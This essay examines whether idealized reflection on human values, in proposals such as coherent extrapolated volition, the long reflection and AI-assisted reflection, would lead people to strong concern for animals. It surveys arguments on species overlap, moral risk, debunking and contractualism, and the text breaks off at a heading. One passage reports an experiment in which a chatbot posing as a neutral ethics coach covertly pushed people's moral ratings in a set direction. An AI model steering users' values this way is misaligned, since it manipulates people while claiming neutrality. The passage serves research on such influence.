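# Whether idealized reflection on human values would extend moral concern to animals

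## What idealized reflection is and what the question asks

Idealized reflection is any process, real or imagined, in which people revise their values with better information, more time, clearer reasoning and more self-knowledge. Several proposals for the long-run future, and for what a very powerful AI should do, give the outcome of such a process more authority than people's present wishes. Their proponents are usually motivated by fear of moral error. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a 2018 interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who thought harder about ethics than almost anyone of his time and still believed that slavery was justified. MacAskill infers that people today very probably hold views that later generations will find just as abominable.

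The treatment of animals is an obvious candidate for such an error, though careful people disagree about whether it is one. The question is whether people, given enough time, knowledge and honest thought, would come to a strong concern for animals or go on putting humans first. The answer is a prediction about what people would come to value, not a judgment about what animals deserve. Someone could think that pigs deserve far better but doubt that humanity would ever agree, or think that animals matter little but expect reflection to make people too soft on them.

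### What Fred asked for and what he wanted

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the underlying idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

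Shopping for animal products often has this form. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe a shopper who wants genuinely free-range eggs, has no time to find out which ones qualify, and may rely on the picture on the packaging. If she saw the hen house, she might well choose another carton without any change in her values.

Yudkowsky's later cases involve more than correcting a factual mistake. In one, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. In another case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what he would want the code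 of a superintelligent AI to look like. Answering would take Fred years of study, and different possible future Freds would write different programs.

Yudkowsky calls what grows across these cases "distance". At short distance, a person would readily agree once someone explained the point. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, their present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

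The egg shopper is at short distance, but it is much less clear how far a typical meat-eater is from a strong concern for animals. Facts about slaughterhouses, or about what a fish can feel, could in principle be discovered, like the diamond in Fred's example, but no such discovery would settle how much a hen's pain should count against a cheaper dinner. And if some people think poorly of animals' minds because they like eating meat, their belief resembles Fred's story about why Steve has to die.

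Yudkowsky warns that, between humans, extrapolation should stop at the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer. An activist who claims that everyone would give up meat after enough thought is speaking for people who disagree, as is a farmer who claims that the activists would calm down after enough thought.

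### CEV, the long reflection and AI-assisted reflection

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than the best humans in every field, do what humans would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought longer, and were more like the people they wish they were. They should also have grown up further together, since people's values develop through contact with others. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, starts from the humans now alive and leaves out other mammals. Yudkowsky did not build a verdict on animals into the plan. He wanted the procedure to identify practices that seem normal now but would later look like crimes. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages as one possibility, but the list also includes sending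 children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools, so it is not really a forecast.

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. In 2018 MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value for ten thousand years, with the risk of extinction near zero and as little as possible locked in. Toby Ord, who took up the idea in *The Precipice*, described it in an interview with Andy Fitch as the second step in a grand strategy for humanity, after securing the species against existential risks, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of its potential. He expects a public conversation that people could join if they wished, lasting perhaps for centuries. MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years, and EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects proposals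 ranging from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, treats the long reflection as one candidate for a viatopia, which is any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. Real people do the thinking in a long reflection and could object along the way, whereas CEV replaces them with a machine's model of them.

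AI-assisted reflection is the use of AI systems to help people work out what they value. Proposals differ in how much they leave to the person. In 2018, MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while humans kept the judgement or handed it over very gradually. He thought it reckless to tell a machine to find out what is right and then do it. Giubilini and Savulescu's "artificial moral advisor" is more modest. The user enters her own principles, and the software gathers the facts and ranks her options. Its advice is therefore conditional, such as "if you want to alleviate animal suffering, go to this restaurant." It would make people who already care about animals more consistent but give those who don't little reason to start, though it could also ask users questions and offer animal welfare as one criterion among several.

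An AI coach proposed in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) would be closer to a counsellor. It would ask probing questions, push back where that would help, and try to separate what the user wants from what she thinks she should want. The same note warns that closely related tools manipulate people's choices. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future with technology far beyond anything now in use, in which each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each starting from a different point and covering millions of years.

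These proposals have an ancestor in ideal-observer theories of ethics. Some philosophers find such a theory already in David Hume and Adam Smith, and Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version in 1952. On Firth's account, to make a moral statement is to say how an ideal observer would react. Firth's observer

- knows every non-ethical fact;
- can hold and picture all of them at once;
- has no stake in the matter;
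- is dispassionate;
- is consistent;
- is normal in all other respects.

The list does not mention species. A smaller version of the question about animals is whether an otherwise normal human being with no personal stake would still favour humans. If Firth is right, people ought to treat animals however ideal reflection would conclude they should. Philosophers who think moral truths don't depend on what anyone would conclude must allow that ideal reflection could be wrong about animals.

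### Where reflection could leave animals

Views about animals vary by degrees, but three endpoints mark the range well enough.

One extreme outcome is indifference, where an animal's suffering would not in itself give anyone a reason to act. Some rules against cruelty could survive, for instance because people who torture dogs may go on to hurt people. Farming would take whatever form served humans best, and people would care about wild animals only as food, as scenery, or as parts of ecosystems that humans need.

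Weak concern is the view that needless cruelty to animals is wrong but that farming them for food may continue. Depending on what counts as "needless", it could require substantial reform or permit most of what farms do now. A strict reading would forbid confining a sow for life just to make pork slightly cheaper, while a loose reading would allow it. Weak concern would also forbid tormenting wild animals for fun, but it would not oblige anyone to do something about their hunger, parasites or predators.

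Under strong concern, animals' interests count enough to end factory farming, even if humans have to give up something that matters to them. The view does not require that a chicken count as much as a person, and it leaves open whether a small farm where animals live well is acceptable. Its consequences for wild animals are less settled and possibly larger. If the pain of a farmed pig is bad enough to justify giving up cheap pork, the pain of a starving deer is presumably bad too, and people would have some reason to relieve it where they could without making things worse. Ord mentioned to Fitch that humans might one day carry Earth's biosphere to thousands of other places. Someone indifferent to animals would judge that prospect by what humans find valuable in nature, while someone with strong concern would also consider what life would be like for all the animals there.

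Finding that people agree, on reflection, that animals matter does not show whether their concern is weak or strong. To tell, one also has to know what they would give up for animals.

The present scale of farming makes this difference important. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that over 70 billion land animals were slaughtered in factory farms by 2025, and that humans kill some 200 million chickens a day. The daily figure comes to about 73 billion a year, so the 70 billion is probably a yearly total. That would be eight or nine animals for every person alive, not counting fish. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. Since then, according to the same essay, meat consumption has risen vastly and the conditions of farmed animals have worsened.

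The treatment of animals got worse over much of the period in which prevailing views on slavery, civil rights and the position of women improved. Forethought suggests one reason why this progress might not extend to animals. People who suffered discrimination could protest, strike and persuade others, but chickens cannot. Any change in animals' favour has to come from humans thinking about them, so the outcome of human reflection matters more to animals than to almost anyone else.

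None of this settles what people would want on reflection. When people buy cheap chicken, they could be like Fred asking for box A because he mistakenly believes it holds the diamond, or the cheap chicken could be what they really want, as the diamond is for Fred.

### Evidence about an endpoint no one has seen

Nobody has observed an ideal reflector. Yudkowsky regretted that people do not have a display in the back of the neck showing their volition. The philosopher Harrison, whom Giubilini and Savulescu cite, objected to Firth that "nothing answers to the description" of an ideal observer. Harrison was criticizing a theory of ethics, but his objection is at least as much of a problem for anyone who wants to know what such an observer would say about animals such as hens.

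The remaining evidence is indirect. It includes philosophical arguments and the rules of the proposed procedures, which partly fix the result in advance. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how information and moral argument affect people's beliefs and diets, and surveys, votes and deliberating groups show what larger numbers of people conclude. Other evidence comes from the religious traditions that adopted nonviolence toward animals and from conversations with AI systems.

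All of these can mislead, though not all in the same direction. A sound argument shows what follows from its premises, but most people may still reject a premise. The philosophers who spend years on animal ethics were probably more sympathetic to animals than average before they began. Surveys mostly record the views of people who eat meat and have given the matter little thought. Forethought makes the general point that humans have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence of where they would end up, even if they would all end up in the same place. A religious community may have practiced nonviolence for many centuries, but its members also inherited beliefs about rebirth that better information might not support.

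An experiment may give its participants only a leaflet or an hour of discussion, so it is hard to tell what they would think after the lifetimes of reflection that the proposals imagine. Forethought compares the difficulty to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. His failure to understand would tell us little about what he would think after a modern education. Likewise, if a leaflet fails to persuade people to stop eating meat, that is only weak evidence that they would still eat it after idealized reflection.

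A change of mind is not automatically better evidence of where reflection leads than a failure to change, because persuasion can be mistaken for reflection. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated how immoral an event was on a scale from one to nine and then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to act as a neutral and empathetic ethics coach, and to push the rating up if the person had started below five and down if they had started above five, without stating the direction. The direction therefore depended on the person's starting rating and not on the merits of the case. The instructions described the aim as a rating that was "more justified and more reflective". The same method could make one person more troubled by battery cages and another less so, and both might feel they had thought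 it through.

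## Arguments that consistency leads to concern for every sentient being

Idealized reflection should at least remove contradictions. Firth's ideal observer is consistent by definition, and a person with unlimited time would presumably notice eventually when two of her beliefs conflict. Several philosophers think that ordinary beliefs about animals conflict. Most people believe that suffering is bad, that babies matter for their own sake and that nobody should hurt a dog for fun, yet most of them also eat meat from factory farms. If these philosophers are right, people could reach strong concern for animals by consistently applying values they already have.

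Logic alone cannot show that reflection would lead people to concern for every sentient being. If two of a person's beliefs imply a claim that she rejects, she can become consistent by accepting the claim or by dropping one of the beliefs. So the outcome depends a good deal on how firmly people hold each premise and what they would have to accept if they dropped it.

### Equal consideration of interests

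The best-known premise is the philosopher Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, from *Animal Liberation* (1975). It holds that an interest counts the same no matter whose it is, so a pig's pain matters as much as an equally bad human pain. Jeff Sebo's *Moral Circle Explosion* illustrates the principle with a choice between saving an elephant and saving a mouse. The principle allows saving the elephant because it can suffer more, but not because a given amount of suffering matters more in an elephant.

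The principle does not require equal treatment. A pig has no interest in voting, so denying it a ballot does it no wrong, and a person who dies may lose plans and friendships that a mouse never had. The principle applies only to sentient beings, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad, because on this view a being that feels nothing has no interests to weigh. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk.

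Michael Huemer supports a similar idea in *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, a series of conversations between two philosophy students, a vegetarian called V and a meat-eater called M. In one example, two people have equally bad headaches, and there is only one pill. One of them has better exam scores and a larger vocabulary, but M agrees that this is no reason to give her the pill. V thinks that how bad a pain is depends only on how it feels, not on the sufferer's intelligence.

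The case shows less than V wants. Both patients are human, and someone could think their pain matters equally because human beings are equals, a reason that does not apply to pigs. V would also give the pill to her own sister before a stranger, and few people would call that a mistake. Shelly Kagan, whose view Sebo contrasts with Singer's, holds that a mouse's pain matters less than an elephant's even when both feel equally bad, because the mouse has less sentience or agency. Most people do not start out believing in equal consideration across species, so an appeal to consistency has to begin from something they do believe.

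### The argument from species overlap

The usual starting point is the conviction that every human being matters, however limited his or her abilities. Let "protection" stand for the strong moral standing that makes it wrong to confine, kill and eat a person. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Any capacity that all humans have, some animals have too.
2. Any capacity that no animal has, some humans lack.
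3. Whether a being has protection depends on whether it has some particular capacity.
4. All humans have protection.
5. Therefore, some animals have protection.

If all humans are protected, and protection depends on having a certain capacity, then all humans must have that capacity, and so must some animals.

The table shows whether a newborn infant, an adult with a severe cognitive disability and a pig each have particular capacities. It also includes some proposed grounds for protection that are not capacities, because defenders of human priority often appeal to them.

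| Proposed basis for protection | Newborn infant | Severely cognitively disabled adult | Pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and abstract reasoning | No | No, or very little | No |
| Ability to take on duties | No | No | No |
| Potential to reason later | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| Belonging to a species whose members normally reason | Yes | Yes | No |
| Having people who love them | Usually | Usually | Rarely |
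| Ability to suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If moral concern depends on reasoning or the ability to take on duties, it excludes babies as well as pigs. Counting the potential to reason would include babies, but may exclude disabled adults who might never learn to reason. If concern depends on being loved, it excludes an orphan nobody cares for and presumably includes a pig kept as a pet. The ability to suffer would include the baby, the disabled adult and the orphan, but it would also include pigs.

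Older writing calls this the argument from marginal cases. Bauer and Svolba keep that name in *Justice at the Margins*, but report that Oscar Horta prefers "species overlap" because "marginal" draws attention to capacities, while the argument also applies to privileged relationships. Some philosophers who support animal rights object to comparing disabled people with animals, whatever the argument is called. *Animal Rights*, a handbook chapter on Sebo's website, cites Eva Kittay and Alice Crary for the objection that the comparison describes disabled people in crude terms and degrades everyone being compared.

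The least popular way out of the argument is to deny that all humans have protection. Bauer and Svolba expect most people to find this repugnant, which seems right, but it is consistent. *Animal Rights* also mentions a worry that people who hear the argument will treat the humans in it worse and the animals no better. People could therefore make their beliefs consistent without becoming kinder.

A much more common response is to deny that protection depends on an individual's own capacities. The philosopher Carl Cohen held that rights belong to humans as a kind, so a person who loses the capacity for moral judgment, or never has it, still has rights. A New York appeals court reasoned similarly in 2014 when it refused to recognise a chimpanzee's right to freedom from unlawful detention. It said that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, and conceded that some humans cannot either, but argued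 that human beings collectively can.

Bauer and Svolba object that nothing in this explains why the kind should matter more than the individual. They then try to repair the argument by appealing to misfortune. A human who will never reason has suffered a terrible loss and a mouse has not, so perhaps the human deserves protection as a victim of bad luck. But a painful experiment would hurt two beings with similar capacities equally, even if only one of them was unlucky. Bauer and Svolba also imagine someone who fully admits the misfortune of severely disabled people and proposes to make the best of it by testing drugs on them. They argue that the proposal appals us because we already believe these people have moral rights, so those rights can't come from the misfortune. They end up defending special standing for humans by appealing to an imagined social contract instead.

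Someone might also be surer that every human has moral protection than she is of any theory about why. She could then stop looking for a capacity that justifies this protection and say that being human is enough. Critics call this speciesism, giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, and compare it to racism, though she may not accept the comparison.

A sentience standard does not cover every human either, because some humans are permanently unconscious. If protection depends on sentience, whatever we owe them must rest on something else, such as their past wishes or their families. This is a smaller problem than leaving out infants, but it means that defenders of the standard also give up the belief that all humans are protected for the same reason. The overlap argument is strong against people who base human priority on reason, and much weaker against people who do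 not.

### Great suffering for small benefits

Huemer's main argument leaves open what gives a being moral standing. V gets M to agree that pain is bad unless it leads to something better, and that it is wrong to knowingly inflict a great deal of suffering on others for relatively minor benefits to oneself. She then describes how the meat industry keeps chickens and pigs in cages where they can barely move, and cuts off pigs' tails and the ends of chickens' beaks without anaesthetic. It follows that the industry is doing something wrong. In *Day 4*, the last of the original conversations, V adds that it is wrong to pay people for immoral behaviour, so buying the industry's products is also wrong.

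M first replies that by "others" he meant other humans. V asks about boys who set a cat on fire for fun, then about boys who burn it as a torch to explore a cave. M admits both seem wrong. Anyone who agrees with him has accepted that an animal's agony can outweigh a minor human convenience, which is roughly what weak concern amounts to. The argument is therefore meant to get people who think cruelty is wrong but farming is fine to apply their own word "needless" to how farms actually operate.

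The argument also works without giving human and animal interests equal weight. When M says that human interests matter a thousand times more, V accepts this for the sake of argument. She says that 56 billion land animals are killed for food each year, nearly all from factory farms, so even after a thousandfold discount, this is equivalent to torturing and killing 56 million people a year. The second edition (Huemer 2025) puts the number of animals at 83 billion, which would be equivalent to 83 million people.

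Totals like these are hard to weigh against the pleasure of billions of meals, but the comparison is easier for one person. Eighty-three billion animals a year is about ten per person. If each lives for around six weeks, as chickens raised for meat typically do, the average person's diet involves about sixty weeks of life on a factory farm every year. If we count animal suffering at a thousandth of human suffering, that is as bad as keeping a human being in such conditions for ten hours a year. Most of us would not do that to a stranger for cheaper meat. At a millionth, the equivalent is about 36 seconds, and many people might think the meat was worth it.

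M raises his figure to a million as soon as he sees the total for a thousand. V replies that he now needs a strange set of beliefs. He must hold that the badness of pain depends on intelligence, jumps by a factor of about a million at some threshold, and then stops rising, so that geniuses count no more than anyone else. The threshold must also lie above every animal that people like to eat. To cover disabled humans, M must add that the average intelligence of one's species can substitute for one's own. He can't explain any of this, and V suspects that he chose each belief so that he could keep eating meat. Her criticism of M is fair, but someone who bases human priority on something other than intelligence doesn't need most of these beliefs.

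The benefits of eating meat may also be larger than "minor" suggests, since meat matters to family traditions and farmers earn their living from it. V tests this in *Day 4* by offering M twenty dollars to order a vegetarian dish, and M would happily take the money. This suggests that M places little value on eating meat at one meal, but it is weak evidence about the value of a lifetime of meals or a farmer's income. One could also deny that heavily discounted harms add up. Many people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one person's death, and someone could say the same about hens if she believed that a hen's misery is no worse than a mild headache.

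On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that this conclusion is deeply revisionary and condemns almost everyone as a moral monster, although Huemer otherwise claims to build on common sense. Huemer answered on Econlib that he gets the same result when he starts from particular cases, since descriptions of what happens on factory farms immediately strike him as horrific. *Day 3* contains a longer reply, which compares the verdict on farming to a fact about folding paper. If you could fold a sheet a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be over seventeen million miles thick. That sounds crazy, but nobody rejects the arithmetic, because the surprise comes from how fast doubling grows. V thinks the verdict on farming sounds crazy for a similar reason. Its moral premises are ordinary, and people are shocked by how many animals there are and how they live.

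The comparison works well against someone who has never thought about the numbers, but less well against Caplan, who knows them and still finds the conclusion absurd. He can treat the absurdity as evidence that the principle about suffering and minor benefits was too broad. Philosophers often revise general principles this way, and it would be odd to forbid it only for animals. But he would still need a narrower principle that permits factory farming and forbids burning the cat, and M never finds one.

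The argument starts from premises that many people with weak concern for animals already hold, and it concludes that factory farming should end. It does not rule out all farming. V says that humane farming might be acceptable, depending on whether animals have a right to life, and she avoids its products because she isn't sure.

### What to do about doubt

V's doubt about humane farming is an instance of a more general argument from moral risk. M says he is 99% sure animals barely count, and V answers that the remaining 1% is enough. V argues that how much risk is acceptable depends on how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is and how good one's reason is for taking the chance. It's wrong to fire a gun into the air even though the bullet will probably hit nobody, and wrong to keep a nuclear bomb in the basement even if it is less likely to kill anyone than a car. If there is a 1% chance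 that Singer is right, V says, the reason to abolish the meat industry is about as strong as the reason to abolish one that tortured and killed 560 million people a year. *Day 2* contains the same calculation for someone who is certain that animal suffering matters 1% as much as human suffering.

In *Animals, Moral Risk and Moral Considerability*, Tanner (2007) combines an appeal to caution with the overlap argument. She argues that because people can't know which theory of moral standing is true, excluding animals needlessly risks serious wrongdoing. She also thinks that humans would benefit from giving animals moral standing, which would make caution easier to defend because it would require less sacrifice.

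One problem with multiplying a wrong's probability by its seriousness is that tiny probabilities of enormous wrongs can dominate everything else. M jokes that if plants might feel pain, we may be obligated to commit suicide. V answers that his own argument would require people to give up only some pleasure at meals, whereas M's would require them to give up their lives, and that the chance of plants feeling pain is far below 1%. Philosophers who think we may ignore some risks disagree about which ones. *Animal Rights* reports proposed cut-offs from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion.

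A more basic difficulty is that V takes the size of the wrong from Singer's theory and the probability from M's doubts. On M's own theory, the wrong is tiny. There is no obvious common unit for comparing the stakes on rival moral theories, and without one the figure of 560 million is more an illustration than a result. V's later version of the argument, in *Day 3*, avoids the problem. She asks M to avoid an action if there is a pretty good chance that it is very wrong, he has no moral reason to do it, and he can avoid it without unreasonable sacrifice. M concedes that he can hardly object, and doubts only that the chance is good enough.

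The argument also has a weakness when used to predict the outcome of idealized reflection. It gives people a reason to be careful while they are unsure, and idealized reflection might leave them less unsure. Someone who became convinced after a thousand years of thought that chickens barely count would have little reason to be cautious. The argument bears mainly on what to do before and during a long reflection, when a society could stop factory farming without having settled whether it was wrong. It would apply to the conclusions reached at the end only if serious doubt remained.

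### Where the belief in human priority comes from

If arguments about animals end in a clash of intuitions, one side may offer a debunking argument, which tries to show that the other side's intuitions come from a source unrelated to whether they are true. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), a paper about which values AI systems should have, adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The trees might still be native to Australia, but you no longer have a good reason to think so.

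The evolutionary version says that natural selection shaped some of our values and does not track moral truth. Dale and Saad cite François Jaquet, who applies it to speciesism. An animal that favoured its own kind would tend to leave more descendants whether or not its kind mattered more. In *Day 3*, V adds causes other than evolution. People tend to approve of whatever their society does, and their feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of individuals affected. They also have an interest in believing that what they eat is morally acceptable, and she points out that slave owners had an interest in believing the same about slavery. She thinks that empathy evolved to help humans get along with others in their group, so it would respond weakly to cows even if cows mattered a great deal.

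If you learn that a pill caused your belief that baobabs are native to Australia, you should give up that belief, but you have no reason to believe that they come from Africa. In the same way, debunking the belief that humans matter more than animals would leave a person with no view about how the two compare, and would not show that they matter equally. To get any further, she would need another argument, such as the overlap argument or an appeal to caution.

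Debunking can also undermine the case for concern for animals. M tells V that she is biased too, because she empathises with animals. V replies that psychopaths' lack of empathy doesn't make them better judges, since they fail to notice what other people feel. Her reply has some force, but it assumes that what others feel is morally relevant, and someone could ask where that belief came from. Aversion to pain is clearly a product of natural selection. Dale and Saad describe broader arguments by Joyce and Sharon Street that would debunk moral beliefs in general, including both the belief that a pig's suffering matters and the belief that humans come first.

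Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer try to limit the argument. On Dale and Saad's summary, they hold that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial benevolence, presumably because selection would not have favoured caring equally about everyone. That may be right about impartiality, but it doesn't explain how we know that suffering is bad. A person could also grant that her own pain is bad for her and still ask why a stranger's pain, or a hen's, gives her a reason to act. Dale and Saad also note that when an argument would undermine a very large share of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to overhaul the beliefs.

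How reflective people would respond to a debunking argument is a separate question. Parents who learn that evolution explains their love for their children do not usually love them less. Someone who learns the origin of her loyalty to other humans might likewise stay as loyal, especially if she never thought of that loyalty as a discovery about the universe. Fred's case was different because he already hoped to outgrow his hatred of Steve. Debunking is most likely to change people who would be embarrassed by the explanation. A person would probably be embarrassed to find that she thought pigs were stupid only because she liked bacon.

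### Whether sentience is a stopping point

If reflection extends people's moral concern beyond their own species, it might not stop at farm animals. Caplan turned this possibility into an objection. He argued that if factory farming were wrong, killing bugs would be wrong too, and since killing bugs isn't wrong, factory farming isn't either. Huemer (2016) replied that it is clearly false that killing bugs would be wrong if factory farming were. In *Day 4*, V gives some of the differences between the two cases. Modern life is almost impossible without killing insects, insects are much less likely to feel pain, and farmers do not raise them in horrible conditions. Animal farming also kills insects, through the crops grown as feed.

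Some of this is now out of date. V's case against insect pain cites a 1984 paper, including its observation that insects go on eating or mating while being eaten. Sebo takes the same observation seriously, but he also cites evidence that flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants, and says he is very unsure. He also writes that insect farms now kill trillions of insects a year, so farmers do now raise insects.

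*Animal Rights* describes the most influential method for such cases, a 2021 framework by the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues. They look for eight kinds of evidence of sentience. Four concern the nervous system, such as whether an animal has receptors for harmful stimuli and whether these connect to brain regions that integrate information. The other four concern behaviour, such as whether the animal weighs a threat against a reward, protects an injury or values a painkiller when hurt. Birch's team concluded that octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and their relatives should count as sentient under British animal welfare law, and the government adopted the recommendation in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The act requires ministers to have regard to animals' welfare, but it does not itself ban boiling lobsters. Gibbons and colleagues (2022), also cited in *Animal Rights*,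 found strong evidence that adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites can feel pain, and substantial evidence for bees and ants.

These findings extend the moral circle by identifying more sentient beings, and Sebo thinks caution extends it further. He believes that only sentient beings have moral standing and that plants are not sentient, but he would still give plants some consideration because he could be wrong on either count. He thinks there is a low but nonzero probability that nematodes, worms with a few hundred neurons, are sentient, and he expects that some AI systems will eventually warrant some consideration too. He concludes that people may have to consider the interests of quintillions of beings.

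He also asks whether sentience is one more arbitrary line, drawn around a property that humans happen to have. A defender of plants could say that consciousness is only one of the tools evolution produced for meeting biological needs, and that a tree has needs without it. Others draw the line at agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals, which a machine might have without feeling anything. The usual defence of sentience is that things can go well or badly from a sentient being's own point of view. A tree can die of thirst, but if it feels nothing, the drought is not unpleasant for it. This seems a much better reason than any M offers for his intelligence threshold, though people who value living things for their own sake will not think it decisive.

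Extending moral concern to more kinds of animals could help or harm those now on farms. Some people, faced with duties to nematodes, would decide that the reasoning had gone wrong and return to the idea that humans come first. Others might accept the duties and conclude that insects took priority over pigs because there are so many of them. Sebo admits that including too much can lead people to favour things over beings that feel. He suggests considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering and, other things equal, giving priority to those more likely to matter. On that rule, pigs and chickens would come well ahead of nematodes, though the far greater number of nematodes could change that.

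## Moral theories that could keep humans first after reflection

On an anthropocentric view, humans count for their own sake and animals count far less, or only indirectly. M, the meat-eater in Huemer's dialogues, defends such a view badly, because he changes it whenever it implies that he should stop eating meat. Several philosophers have defended such views more carefully. If any of these views is reflectively stable, meaning that its holder would keep it after idealized reflection, then people could think for a very long time and still put humans first.

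### What consistency cannot rule out

Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) argues that consistency excludes much less than many philosophers hope. One of what she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", invented by Derek Parfit, does not mind the prospect of agony as long as it will come on a Tuesday. Another, from Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula who knows all the facts, reasons perfectly, and wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Street thinks that such a Caligula would be making no mistake, because a person's reasons come from what that person values. The rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him, but he would not share them. She also thinks that he would be much more alien than he sounds, since no human has values like that.

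If Caligula can be coherent, so can someone who loves people and cares nothing for pigs. Philosophers who think moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes will say she is wrong about pigs, but most of them can agree that she does not contradict herself. Reflection could therefore leave her view unchanged. But someone who cared equally about every sentient being could be just as consistent, so coherence does not favour putting humans first.

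Real people's values are harder to make consistent than Caligula's because there are more of them. Most people think it is wrong to burn a cat for fun and would be appalled by a proposal to farm orphans. A theory that keeps humans first without giving up these convictions has to explain both. The species-overlap argument rules out the simplest such theory, that only beings who can reason matter.

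### Morality as an agreement among rational agents

Contractualists hold that moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree on under suitable conditions. In *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers uses this idea to defend the slogan "Humans in, animals out." He assumes that most animals consciously feel pain and fear, and he thinks that even bees have beliefs and desires. But in his view animals lack rational agency, which he defines as the ability to govern one's behaviour by universal rules and to consider what would happen if most people followed a given rule. Rational agents make the rules to govern their dealings with one another, so the rules will protect every rational agent, including any on Mars.

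Babies and people with severe dementia can't take part in this agreement, so Carruthers needs another reason to protect them. He argues that people must be able to live by the rules without being brainwashed, and that they care about their children and ageing parents as deeply as they care about anything. If the law protected a baby only as its parents' property, the state could use the baby in a painful experiment and pay compensation, and the parents would fight back. The agents making the agreement would foresee this and give all humans moral standing. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book, he adds a slippery-slope argument that also covers an orphan whom nobody loves. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or a slow learner from a severely disabled person, so giving rights in proportion to reasoning ability would invite people to exclude more and more humans.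 Carruthers argues that the line between humans and other animals is easy to see and hard to abuse.

The obvious objection is that many societies allowed infanticide or abandoned the old and were stable. Carruthers replies that those societies relied on traditional beliefs that would not survive modern criticism, and that most of them were so close to starvation that letting someone die need not have meant denying that he mattered. This is plausible for people in the Arctic who left behind relatives too frail to travel, but less convincing as a general account. His reply also shows that, on this theory, the protection of babies depends on facts about human psychology.

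People also love their pets, and activists have used violence on behalf of laboratory animals. Carruthers does not think either fact gives animals a place in the agreement. The activists act on moral beliefs, which the parties may not rely on when they work out what morality is. Attachment to pets is weaker than attachment to children and may not exist in every culture. He also suggests that the parties might arrange society so that people did not form attachments that interfere with correct moral decisions.

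Carruthers argues that hurting an animal for fun is wrong because it shows that a person is cruel, and that cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to hurt other humans. In his example, Astrid, a rich woman who has left Earth for ever in a private rocket, gets bored and uses her cat as a dart-board. Nobody will ever find out, so the reason it is wrong can't be that it upsets animal lovers. He supports his account with a second case, in which Astrid's grandfather dies and she feeds his body to the cat in small pieces. He had always told her that he didn't care what happened to his corpse, so she harms nobody and violates no right. Yet most people would think that she had done something wrong, apparently because of the attitude it reveals.

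The implications for farming depend on people's motives. In *Contractualism and Character*, another chapter of the 1992 book, Carruthers argues that farm-hands who cause animals considerable suffering are earning a living, and that their employers are trying to keep a business competitive. Neither motive is trivial, so neither group need be cruel. He allows that cheaper meat may be a trivial reason for a society to have factory farms, but he thinks moral criticism can apply only to the character of individuals, not to the practice as a whole. He rejects reorganising the economy out of respect for animal lovers, even with compensation for the workers, because he thinks concern for animals distracts people from humans who are starving. He concludes that contractualists should want to "roll back the tide" of popular concern for animal welfare.

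This argument does not account for customers. Carruthers condemns hunting for sport because its pleasures are trivial compared with the suffering it causes. A shopper who knows how a hen lived and buys the eggs to save a little money seems to have an equally trivial motive, but Carruthers discusses only the motives of people who work on farms or own them. Most shoppers could plead ignorance, though not after idealized reflection. He could answer that buying eggs is so remote from the hen that a kind person can do it without becoming less kind to people. That is probably true, since many gentle people eat cheap eggs. But on this answer the hen's suffering matters only through its connection to how people treat each other. Carruthers accepts this implication. He thinks that in a culture where people slowly strangle dogs to improve the taste of the meat, and nobody connects this with how they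 treat each other, the act may not be cruel.

In *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, Boonin-Vail argues that Carruthers's own premises support much more protection for animals than they now have. For example, if the contracting parties did not know who they were going to be, any of them might turn out to be someone who finds factory farms unbearable. Carruthers regards that kind of sympathy as admirable when it does not get in the way of more important things. He has to answer that it does get in the way, so his verdict on farming depends heavily on the empirical claim that sympathy for animals leaves less sympathy for people. He offers little evidence for this claim. He also holds that cruelty to animals is a sign of cruelty to people in Western societies, which suggests, if anything, that the two kinds of sympathy increase together.

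### Scanlon's wider view

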